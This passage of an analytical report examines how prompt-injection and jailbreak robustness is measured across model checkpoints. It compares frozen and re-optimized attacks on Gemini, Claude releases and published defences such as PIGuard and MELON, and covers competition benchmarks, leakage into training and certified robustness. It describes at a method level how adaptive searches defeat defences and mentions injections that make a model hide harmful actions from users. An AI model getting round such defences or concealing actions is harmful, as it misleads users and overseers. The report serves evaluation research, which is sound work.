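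Each of three attacks had a non-adaptive version, which ignored the defence, and an adaptive version, which searched for prompts with the defence in place. In papers on prompt injection, such a search is often enough for an attack to be called adaptive. Under the definitions used so far, the attack is re-optimized, not adaptive, unless someone also redesigns it for the defence.

In 24 comparisons, covering three attacks on eight defences, the adaptive version of the attack did better in 15, equally well in one and worse in eight. The count alone is weak evidence that searching against the defence helps, since, setting aside the tie, 23 tosses of a fair coin give at least 15 heads about one time in ten. The size of the differences matters more. Google DeepMind reports that Spotlighting and self-reflection, in which the model checks its own behaviour, seemed successful against non-adaptive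 attacks but were much less effective against adaptive ones.

The adaptive version did worse in eight cases, even though the attacker had more information and could have reused the non-adaptive prompts. The researchers suggest that some defences masked the signal that guides the search, as gradient masking does in image classifiers. For example, if a classifier blocks every candidate prompt in the first few rounds, the results don't show which candidates nearly worked. A search run without the defence gets useful feedback, and some of the prompts it finds may happen to pass the classifier.

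For two defences, an evaluator who kept only the adaptive results would have badly underestimated the risk:

| Defence | Highest non-adaptive success | Highest adaptive success |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Classifier on retrieved data | 68.2% | 14.8% |

Prompts that beat the classifier in 68.2% of cases already existed, so the adaptive score of 14.8% can only mean that the search failed. The non-adaptive attacks probably did so well against the perplexity filter because fluent text is not improbable. The masking hypothesis fits these results, but chance or a small search budget could produce similar results, and a count of 24 cases cannot show which of the three explanations is right.

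Both versions give valid lower bounds on V, so it is sensible to keep both and report the higher one. Dropping the non-adaptive results because those attacks are less sophisticated would have made the classifier look more than four times as effective as it was against the best available attack.

Other researchers have run into the same problem. *RAISED* (2026) presents a way of training agents to resist prompt injection and tests it with PISmith, an attack that trains a language model to write injections for a particular target. The attack received no signal for telling better candidates from worse ones. The paper does not report these runs as evidence of robustness, and it limits its claims to fixed attacks. This is the right way to treat a failed search, but the defence's resistance to re-optimized attacks remains unknown.

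In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated attack that uses a language model to improve existing injections over a few rounds. It sometimes scored below the fixed attacks. This can happen because the program returns the best prompt it has newly written, even if an original injection scored higher. Including the original injections in the final selection would fix this with almost no extra computation.

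### Fixed and adaptive attacks on other defences

Published defences have generally fared worse than Gemini 2.5 when researchers developed new attacks against them. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve of them and reached success rates above 90% for most, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. The twelve included prompt changes, special training, filters and schemes that rely on a secret unknown to the attacker. Spotlighting let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the attacks optimized against it.

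One of their results shows how much redesigning an attack can add to re-optimizing it. MELON is a defence that runs the model a second time with a different request and looks for suspicious similarities between the two runs. Attacks from a search that used no knowledge of this design succeeded 76% of the time, and the rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew the design.

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because an optimized attack can exploit an automatic judge instead of the model. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded on every test. The comparison somewhat favors the people, since hundreds of them were trying, but it is still clear evidence that the automated search missed attacks.

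Averages from another comparison are less dramatic. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences around Qwen3-4B. Taking the most successful attack on each defence and averaging over the seven gives 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones:

| Defence | Best fixed attack | Best adaptive attack |
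|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |

The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, and the adaptive ones ran on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable. The undefended model has no defence to adapt to, yet its rate rises by 11.3 points under the adaptive attacks. The average rise for the seven defences is 20.1 points, so more than half of it might come from easier cases and generally stronger attacks. On a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the average rise for the defences was 11.5 points, compared with 4.5 for the undefended model.

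The gap also varies widely around the average from one defence to another. It is 2 points for Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the retrieved text, and 44 points for PIGuard, a classifier that looks for injections. PIGuard looks nearly as good as MetaSecAlign under fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeed against it twice as often as against MetaSecAlign.

Five of the six adaptive attacks were weak on their own. Against the undefended Qwen3-4B, each succeeded in between 17.5% and 35% of cases, while the best fixed attack succeeded in 46.2% of cases on a harder set. Only the sixth, a genetic search with up to 200 queries per case, did better. If the researchers had run only one of the other five, they could have concluded that optimizing an attack makes it worse.

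Three of these studies tested PIGuard against adaptive attacks, which succeeded 28%, 50% and 71% of the time. Ma and colleagues measured the 28% on GPT-4o-mini, where the fixed attacks never succeeded. Their attacker learned only whether an injection had worked, while the attacker in the 71% test, by Nasr and colleagues, also received PIGuard's confidence score. The studies also used different underlying models and tasks, so the rates do not isolate the effect of that extra information. They do show that a defence's adaptive success rate varies with the test setup.

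### Adaptation or more attempts

Adaptive attacks usually get more attempts than fixed ones, which by itself raises their success rate (see the first section). In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had a language model attack other models in 21 scenarios, for up to 15 rounds each. The attacker could read the defender's earlier replies, but the defender had no memory of earlier rounds. The attack success rate was 0% to 1% counting only the first round, and 8.3% to 19.0% counting all 15.

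If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.14

That falls in the middle of the observed range, even though the calculation includes no adaptation. The calculation assumes that all scenarios are equally hard. If the successes came from a few easy scenarios, repetition would add less and learning from the replies would have to explain more. Giving the attacker 15 attempts without showing it the replies would settle how much each contributes.

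The same precaution applies to Gemini. A fresh search tries many prompts and keeps the best, so its score should ideally be compared with the best score from an equally large set of old prompts, not with their average. The 1,799 frozen prompts had an overall success rate of 18% on Gemini 2.5, but the best few may have done considerably better. This is another reason not to attribute the whole difference between the frozen and fresh results to transfer decay.

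### From defences to checkpoints

A test of a defence usually compares two attacks on one system, but a claim about training compares two checkpoints. That claim therefore depends on how the gap between frozen and fresh attacks changes between the checkpoints, as the first section showed. A large gap at the end of training shows that the final frozen score is too low, but not whether robustness rose or fell.

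A developer also can't correct a score from frozen attacks by adding a typical gap from the literature. The gaps for the seven defences on Qwen3-4B range from 2 to 44 points. They also don't measure transfer decay, because the fixed attacks were stock templates, not attacks optimized on an earlier version of the defended model.

Defences that work by training come closest, because the model before and after the training makes two checkpoints. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* includes one such comparison. Its researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a mixture of stock attacks and attacks that another language model had learned to write against it. They made a second version that also learned to reason about whether each action served the user's task. Both then faced fixed attacks of kinds missing from their training, and a fresh genetic search:

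| Model | Fixed attacks, average | Fresh genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 19.6% | 40.0% |
| After fine-tuning with reasoning | 4.2% | 27.5% |

Fine-tuning with reasoning lowered attack success by similar amounts in the two tests, 29 points under fixed attacks and 30 under fresh ones. The stock templates had never fitted the original model very closely, so changing the weights weakened them less than it weakened prompts optimized on Gemini 2.0. But they greatly understated the remaining vulnerability, since their 4.2% success rate was less than a sixth of the genetic search's.

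Training also made the model worse at ordinary tasks. The share it completed without any attack fell from 61.9% to 49.5% after plain fine-tuning, and to 54.6% with reasoning. Some of the apparent gain in robustness may therefore be a loss of competence, the explanation Google's developers gave for Flash-Lite. After plain fine-tuning, the success rate of one of the five fixed attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, even though the average fell. The genetic search used only 40 cases, so the 17.5-point fall in its success rate after plain fine-tuning amounts to seven cases.

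## Successive commercial releases under fixed and adaptive tests

Google DeepMind published results for both saved and fresh attacks on Gemini. For most commercial releases, outsiders depend on system cards, in which developers describe their tests of a new model. Readers often have to work out from a sentence or two about the method whether the attacks were saved or fresh.

### Attacks saved from a competition

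Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a three-week competition in which 464 people tried indirect prompt injections on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

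Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,679 attacks by sampling up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario. They replayed these on the 13 models and two others. Since every attack had already succeeded against at least one model, success rates were much higher than in the competition, at 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% for Opus 4.5.

An attack needed only one success to qualify, and many failed when replayed on the same model. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks worked again, so the selection effect described in the first section could still be large.

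The choice of models in the competition also affects later comparisons. The benchmark's attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, and 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was. The benchmark included attacks found on the older model but none found on the newer one. With at most nine attacks in each of 41 scenarios, those found on Gemini 2.5 Pro made up no more than 369 of the 2,679, or 14%. Even if all of them worked on the older model and none on the newer one, they would explain only 14 of the 29 points. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore more resistant to attacks found on other models, but this comparison does not measure its resistance to fresh attacks.

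Most of the benchmark is uninformative for a very robust model. None of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL, a vulnerable open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. Only 44 attacks were found on Opus 4.5, and these succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. A strong new release's score may therefore depend on a few dozen attacks.

Many attacks resemble each other. One participant used a single template, which presents the conversation as a simulation, to write 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. A model that learns to ignore this template would pass many tests at once.

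### Possible leakage into training

Dziemian and colleagues gave each partner laboratory all the attack data on its own models and on open-weight models, to support research on robustness. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received all the attack data. The public received the evaluation software and 95 attacks on Qwen that did not work on any closed model.

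Dziemian and colleagues do not report that any laboratory trained on these attacks, and neither does Anthropic when it presents its own results on Gray Swan's tests. We can only infer whether any did. A laboratory would have had good reason to, since training on known attacks could protect users.

Such training would lower later scores even if the model learned little beyond the wording of the saved attacks. It could also teach the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text more generally, which would help against new attacks. A score on a fixed test can't distinguish these outcomes, as the "purple" experiments showed.

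The sharing terms allow a partial check for leakage. Anthropic was due to receive the attacks found on Claude and open-weight models, but not those found on GPT or Gemini. If a new Claude model improved much more on the shared attacks than on the unshared ones, leakage would be a plausible explanation. Participants reused attacks between models, so the unshared group may contain close copies of shared attacks, which would weaken the check.

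### From Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 new scenarios. Gray Swan had selected 1,130 competition attacks that worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. With one attempt, the rates were 0.2% and 0.5%.

Both models faced the same fixed attacks, but the low success rates leave few successes to compare. In a later version of the test, one model faced 1,804 attacks in 7,124 runs, about four runs per attack. If Gray Swan did the same in July, the single-attempt rates correspond to about nine successes against Opus 5 and 23 against Opus 4.8. That difference suggests a real improvement on these attacks, but there are too few successes to measure its size precisely.

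The blogger cozypet points out that Anthropic reported Opus 4.8 to be less robust to prompt injection than Opus 4.7. Part of the gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 may therefore be a recovery of the robustness lost after Opus 4.7.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt and 33.6% for ten on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. By mid-2026, Anthropic had replaced its previous competition benchmark because several releases had scored at or near the maximum. Replacing a saturated benchmark makes new differences between releases visible, but the new scores cannot be compared directly with the old ones.

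Anthropic also reported three tests under the heading of adaptive attackers. Two use Shade, an attack program from Gray Swan that improves through search and reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates for models that reason before answering ("thinking"), without extra safeguards:

| Test | Models used to develop the attacks | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition attacks, 15 attempts | Competition targets | 5.5% | 2.0% |
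| Shade, coding | Earlier models | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Shade, computer use | Not stated | 7.14% | 0.54% |
| Browser | Opus 4.7 | 31.5% | 3.70% |

At least three of the four tests are frozen suites in the sense used so far. The coding attacker trained on the test scenarios against earlier models, and Gray Swan then ran it unchanged on Opus 5, though it may still react to the model's replies. In July, Anthropic described the browser test as adaptive. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic explained that the attacks had been developed on Opus 4.7 and no longer called the test adaptive.

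For earlier models, Anthropic had also reported a live bug bounty, in which people attacked the newest model directly. The bounty for Opus 5 was not ready when the card came out.

Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cited an attack success rate of zero in 129 browser scenarios. That test used old attacks on a model with two added safeguards, one that inspects incoming text and another that blocks dangerous actions. The 3.70% in the table is for the model without those safeguards.

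### A stronger attacker on the same model

By September, Gray Swan had trained a stronger coding attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. It faced the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports these success rates with thinking on and without its defences against prompt injection:

| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
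| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |

Opus 5 looked more robust than either Fable model under the older attacker, but the least robust of the four under the stronger one, which broke it in all 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this threat model much more permissive than a real attack because the attacker had trained on the test scenarios. That is a fair reason not to read 90.93% as the risk to a typical user. But the older attacker had also trained on those scenarios, and its low scores did not show how much a better attack could achieve.

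Fable 5.1's figures also include answers from the older Opus 4.8, which responds instead when a request triggers Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier. Under the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was on Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a success. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would resist the attacker without the classifier, which had already diverted the requests that looked most like cyberattacks.

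The same figures offer a rough estimate for Opus 4.8, which has no row of its own in the table. If successes made up 56.87% of all attempts and all fell within the 64% that Opus 4.8 answered, the attacker beat Opus 4.8 about 89% of the time:

0.5687 / 0.64 ≈ 0.89

In July, the older attacker's success rate was 7.03% on Opus 4.8 and 0.56% on Opus 5. Under the stronger attacker, the two models look about equally vulnerable, at roughly 89% and 91%. This comparison is only an estimate, because the 89% covers requests that the classifier selected, and Opus 4.8 also answered some of the requests counted under Opus 5. Still, it gives reason to doubt that the large gain in July would hold against stronger attacks.

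Opus 4.8 produced some of the responses in the Opus 5 test, but this probably does not change that conclusion. Under the older attacker, Opus 4.8 produced 57% of the valid responses. If its share was the same under the stronger attacker and all of its responses were compromised, Opus 5 itself would still have failed on about 79% of the requests it answered. Anthropic confirms that some attacks succeeded against Opus 5 directly.

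### Settings that changed between the two cards

Opus 5's scores also changed between July and September on tests with similar or identical attacks. The success rate of the same older coding attacker rose from 0.56% to 2.68%. The September test included the switch to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 had failed at its July rate of 7.03% on 57% of responses, it would have contributed 4 percentage points, more than the whole September score.

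On the competition benchmark, Opus 5's attack success rate for 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks, and Anthropic had begun to require the classifiers during outside tests. For the two Fable models, Anthropic found that answers from the substitute model were no less robust on this benchmark, so the newer attacks are the likelier cause. If so, the July suite was understating Opus 5's vulnerability within about two months.

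Gray Swan also found that earlier runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had allowed thinking, because a default setting had changed. In the computer-use test, the July figures had shown a fall from 6.21% for Opus 4.8 to 0.39% for Opus 5. The corrected rate for Opus 5 was 3.57%, which reduced the improvement from nearly sixteen-fold to less than two-fold and showed that a changed model setting can distort a comparison even when the attacks stay the same.

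### Three Claude releases and two attackers

Outside researchers have rerun automated attacks on Claude releases without access to the weights. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), used 7,826 harmful requests. Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, then Fable 5.1 some months later.

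Two attacks, TAP and PAP, ran in full on all three models. Google DeepMind had also used TAP on Gemini. PAP uses a language model to rewrite the request once in a persuasive form, without feedback. A panel of five judge models from different companies then reviewed the answers that the attack's own scorer had flagged, and an attack counted as successful if at least four judges rated the answer harmful. These results are from the revised study; an earlier panel had three judges, one of which had confirmed almost every answer.

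| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP and PAP together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Static templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The static templates almost never succeeded in 46,956 attempts on each of two models. A developer who relied on them would have thought both models nearly invulnerable and had little chance of noticing a later change.

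Franco concludes that robustness improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and then declined in Fable 5.1. The comparison of the two Fable models is weaker than the table suggests, because the language model that wrote the attacks also changed. The first round used a version of Qwen3-32B and the second a version of Qwen3.8-27B, both modified so that they would not refuse. For PAP, the study therefore covers only two of the four combinations needed:

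| Model that wrote the PAP attacks | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.42% | Not run |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Not run | 7.63% |

The rise of 7.21 points could come from the target, the attacker or both. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would show how much each contributed.

Franco gives reasons to think that the attacker does not explain everything. The two attackers are similar in size and origin. A stronger attacker should have raised success on every kind of harm, but TAP's success on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. The drop is good evidence that the target changed, at least for those requests.

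The third reason is less convincing. Franco expects a stronger attacker to help about equally in every attack, whereas the gap between the Fable models was far larger under PAP than under TAP. But a better writer could easily matter more in PAP, which gets one rewrite and no feedback, than in TAP, which can make up for weak writing by trying again. Among answered prompts, the study's table gives TAP rates of 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1, which contradicts Franco's claim that the gap disappears entirely.

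The scorer that guided TAP also changed, from a separate model to the attacker itself. The judges saw only the answers that this scorer flagged, so more successes would go uncounted if the scorer were stricter. The judges confirmed 93.8% of the flagged TAP answers from Fable 5.1 and 59.9% of those from Fable 5. Stricter flagging is one possible reason for the higher rate for Fable 5.1, in which case its TAP score may be too low.

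### Prompts that received no answer

The three models also differed in how often they replied. Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91.0% of the prompts, Fable 5 to 56.1% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. An empty response can't count as harmful, so Franco recalculated the rates for answered prompts only:

| Attack, answered prompts only | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
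| PAP | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 disappears under TAP, but large differences remain under PAP. Franco takes these as the main evidence that the models really differ.

The right calculation depends on the purpose. A measure of how often an attacker gets harmful text should include empty responses in the total, since they protect the user as well as refusals do. The rate among answered prompts better describes how a model behaves when it answers, but each model answered a different set of prompts. Suppose two models give harmful answers to the same 5 of 100 requests, but one answers all 100 and the other only 50. The overall rate is 5% for both, while the rates among answered prompts are 5% and 10%, which makes the more cautious model look worse. A fairer comparison would use only the prompts that both models answered and separately report the share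 each left unanswered.

It would also help to know why a response was empty, because these figures don't distinguish a model's refusal from a separate classifier's block or a technical fault, and only a refusal is evidence about the weights. Under TAP, the success rate on cybersecurity requests was 11.4% for Opus 4.8 and about 1% for the Fable models. A classifier that blocked such requests could produce this pattern, but so could better training.

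The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many of the five judges must agree. If one vote is enough, Opus 4.8 is more vulnerable, at 10.39% compared with 9.91% for Fable 5.1. If all five must agree, Fable 5.1 is more vulnerable, at 4.11% compared with 1.37% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 has the lowest rate at every threshold, but that result depends on the change of attacker and the number of unanswered prompts.

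### The case for fixed tests

A fixed test avoids the problem of a changing attacker. The 2023 study *Robustness Over Time* used fixed adversarial text to compare successive versions of language models. Fixed inputs also let an independent organisation test different companies' models in the same way, which helps because developers do not all publish the same measurements. VentureBeat noted in 2026 that an outside test of GPT-5.2 showed jailbreak success rising from 4.3% to 78.5% in conversations of several turns, and that OpenAI's own system card had no equivalent figures.

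The most thorough recent attempt comes from MLCommons, an industry and research consortium. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. Each model received every prompt both in plain form and transformed by known jailbreak techniques, and the same evaluators scored both sets. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% with the plain prompts to 18.65% with the transformed ones, a difference of 7.57 points that they call the Resilience Gap.

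The plain prompts show whether a new release answers more harmful requests in general or only when someone disguises them. Without them, as in the Tulu 3 results, a model that complied with more requests overall would also have looked easier to attack.

However, the gap should not be interpreted alone. A model that is unsafe on 1% of plain prompts and 11% of attacked ones has a larger gap (10 points) than a model with rates of 20% and 25% (5 points), but it is safer in both conditions. Maple and colleagues therefore treat baseline safety and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties.

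The evaluators keep the attacks secret to make it harder for developers to train on them and to avoid helping attackers. Secrecy is easier to maintain with open-weight models, which evaluators can run on their own machines. A company that hosts a closed model receives every test prompt, so even a secret suite becomes less trustworthy each time someone uses it on that company's models.

The same attacks also test models unequally if one of those models was used to develop them. In the July system card, Anthropic warned that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score was not directly comparable because competition participants had developed attacks on it. By September, Anthropic reported the benchmark only for models that had not been competition targets. This makes comparisons between the remaining models fairer, but it leaves out some older releases whose results a developer would need to track robustness over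 time.

A model can also score low on a fixed test because it fails to understand the attack. Three of the five larger models in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain prompts. Maple and colleagues suggest explanations including real robustness, errors by the automatic evaluators, and failure to interpret the transformed text. Some models may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside it is harmless. Adding harmless requests transformed in the same way would help separate these explanations, because a model that understood the transformed text and refused only harmful requests would still answer them.

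## What a claim about robustness over training requires

Fixed tests are easy to repeat, but in most of the cases so far, updating the attack changed the conclusion. Sometimes researchers had reused a set of saved inputs, and sometimes they had generated new inputs for every model but kept an algorithm that no longer worked.

| Case | Fixed | Renewed | Change in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
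| Defensive distillation | Original attack, rerun at each temperature | Attack redesigned for distilled networks | Success of 0.5% became 96% |
| FGSM training on CIFAR-10 | FGSM, rerun on the current weights | PGD instead of FGSM | A 43-point gain became a total loss of robustness |
| "Purple" training of Llama-IT | Suffixes from the earlier checkpoint | Suffixes and search settings | Success of 0% became 91% |
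| KataGo, December 2023 to May 2024 | Adversary trained on the December network | Adversary trained on the May network | A 62-point fall became a 10-point rise |
| Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 | 1,799 prompts | Fresh searches | A 74-point fall became 46 points (email) or 5 (calendar) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, coding | Older attack program | Stronger attack program | A 6-point fall became no clear change |
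| Adversarially trained Pythia classifiers | GCG algorithm | All suffixes, with twice the steps used in training | A fall from above 90% to below 20% held up |

In six of the seven rows, the improvement shrank, disappeared or reversed. This proportion is not an estimate of how often frozen attacks give misleading results, because researchers have more reason to rerun a test and publish the result when they already doubt the first one.

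### Four claims and the evidence for them

"The model became more robust" can mean several different things:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A known suite succeeds less often | The same suite, judge and settings on both checkpoints |
| Attackers with a stated budget succeed less often | Fresh attacks of several kinds, tuned to each checkpoint, with equal budgets |
| A successful attack costs more | Success rates at many budgets, including those of the cheapest known attack |
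| No allowed attack succeeds | A proof or certificate |

Replaying saved attacks is enough to support a claim about robustness to a known suite of attacks, even if the model has only learned to recognize those attacks. The claim is worth making when the attacks are widely circulated.

A claim about attackers with a stated budget also covers methods nobody has tried yet, and a better algorithm may achieve more with the same budget. Tests can therefore support the claim but can't establish it. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computation, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They would not consider a defence computationally secure if a cluster of GPUs could defeat it in 24 hours. That seems a sensible standard for a release decision. Comparing checkpoints with a smaller budget is still informative, as long as the developer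 states the budget.

Claims about how much computation an attacker needs are easy to overstate, because the attacker can choose the method that needs the least. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. To reach 50% success, GCG needed 20 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest. Template attacks needed less computation than GCG on both models, and needed only 2.8 times as much on the largest as on the smallest. An attacker who can use either method therefore needs only 2.8 times as much computation for the largest model.

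Query counts are also hard to compare when the attacks achieve different success rates. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* lists how many queries each search used to find its best prompt. In the calendar scenario, TAP used 4,320 queries to find a prompt that succeeded 100% of the time on Gemini 2.0, and 2,160 to find one that succeeded 94.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The attack on the newer model took half as many queries, but it was also less successful. A fairer measure would be the number of queries needed to reach the same success rate on both models, averaged over several searches.

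### Certificates from randomized smoothing

A failed search can't rule out every allowed attack, however long it runs, but for some threat models a mathematical certificate can. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier from an ordinary image classifier. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label.

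Suppose the original classifier gives label A to at least a share p_A of the noisy copies, and any other label to at most p_B. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for every perturbation whose Euclidean length is below

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

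The guarantee works because shifting the image slightly also shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly. The two clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies with label A can fall only by a limited amount. Cohen and colleagues calculate the largest possible fall, which occurs when the boundary between the labels is flat and perpendicular to the shift. The formula assumes nothing else about the original classifier, so it applies to networks of any size.

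Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. On 500 ImageNet photographs, a smoothed classifier labelled 67% correctly and had certificates at a radius of 0.5 for 49%. Therefore, at most 27% of the correctly labelled images (18 in 67) could be vulnerable within that radius.

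The 27% is an upper bound on the worst-case vulnerability V, whereas attacks give lower bounds. Proving that V fell requires both kinds of bound. If attacks break 60% of images at the earlier checkpoint and certificates prove that V is at most 27% at the later one, V fell by at least 33 points on those images. Attacks alone can't prove a fall, because they can't rule out that V is 100% at the later checkpoint. Proving a rise requires certificates for the earlier checkpoint and successful attacks on the later one.

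These certificates cover the smoothed classifier, so the developer has to deploy that version and accept its lower accuracy on clean images. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, so certifying 500 would take about 15 hours at each checkpoint.

The threat model is also narrow. Changing every colour value in a 224-by-224 image by 4/255, a common limit in ImageNet tests, produces a perturbation of Euclidean length about 6, twelve times the certified radius. This kind of smoothing doesn't carry over to a chatbot that has to withstand any prompt, because the allowed inputs don't all lie within a small distance of a known one. Certification software can also have errors. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verification tools.

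### A worked cross-checkpoint table

For most models, then, a developer has to rely on attacks. Suppose a developer saves three checkpoints, optimizes attacks on each, and runs all the attacks on all the checkpoints. In this invented example, the success rates in percent are:

| Attacks optimized on | Checkpoint 0 | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 0 | 90 | 40 | 15 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 75 | 80 | 45 |
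| Checkpoint 2 | 50 | 60 | 30 |

The top row shows a frozen suite, whose success rate falls by 75 points, from 90% to 15%. The re-optimized rates, on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, are 90%, 80% and 30%. This 60-point fall seems to confirm that most of the improvement is real.

The last column contradicts this. Attacks from checkpoint 1 succeed on 45% of items at checkpoint 2, while attacks optimized on checkpoint 2 itself succeed on only 30%. The new search missed working attacks that it could have found, much as some of KataGo's adversaries stalled.

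Suppose the developer finds that the search was stopping too early and fixes it. The repaired attack succeeds on 70% of items at checkpoint 2, 20 points lower than at checkpoint 0. The other 55 points of the frozen suite's decline came from its worsening fit to the model. Only 10 points of the improvement came between checkpoints 1 and 2, rather than the 50 measured before the repair.

The developer should also run the repaired attack on checkpoints 0 and 1. Otherwise the last checkpoint is tested with a better algorithm than the others, and the measured 20-point fall could understate the real one.

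Comparing results within the column revealed the problem only because the older attacks happened to transfer well. If they had succeeded on 25% of items instead of 45%, the failed search would have looked normal. The absence of a visible problem in a column is therefore only weak evidence that the search worked.

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, give a real table with the same problem. They trained one small network design on CIFAR-10 in two ways. One network learned from the correct labels in the usual way, and the other guessed a label and received a reward when it was right. Their accuracies under PGD correspond to these error rates:

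| Attacks made on | Ordinary network | Reward-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.2% | 91.7% |
| Reward-trained network | 51.6% | 51.2% |

Reward training appears to reduce the error rate by 43 points when each network is tested with attacks made on that network. But attacks made on the ordinary network work almost as well on the reward-trained one. When the stronger attack against each network is used, the difference is only 2.5 points. Accuracy under the improved PGD in AutoAttack was also similar, at 15.4% for the ordinary network and 16.7% for the reward-trained one.

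Zou and colleagues found that the reward-trained network had smaller gradients, which often changed direction from one attack step to the next, so PGD made little progress. If the ordinary and reward-trained networks had been successive checkpoints, attacks generated against the ordinary network and then frozen would have given nearly the right answer, while rerunning PGD would have suggested a large gain in robustness.

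### Success by any attack

Even the highest rate in a column can understate vulnerability, because different attacks can break different items. Take 100 items at checkpoint 2 in the invented example:

| Attack | Items broken | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired attack on checkpoint 2 | 1 to 70 | 70 |
| Attacks from checkpoint 1 | 36 to 80 | 45 |
| Attacks from checkpoint 0 | 71 to 85 | 15 |

Together, the attacks break items 1 to 85, so their combined success rate is 85%, although no single attack exceeds 70%. The combined rate is a better lower bound on V. The weakest attack still contributes, because it is the only one that breaks items 81 to 85.

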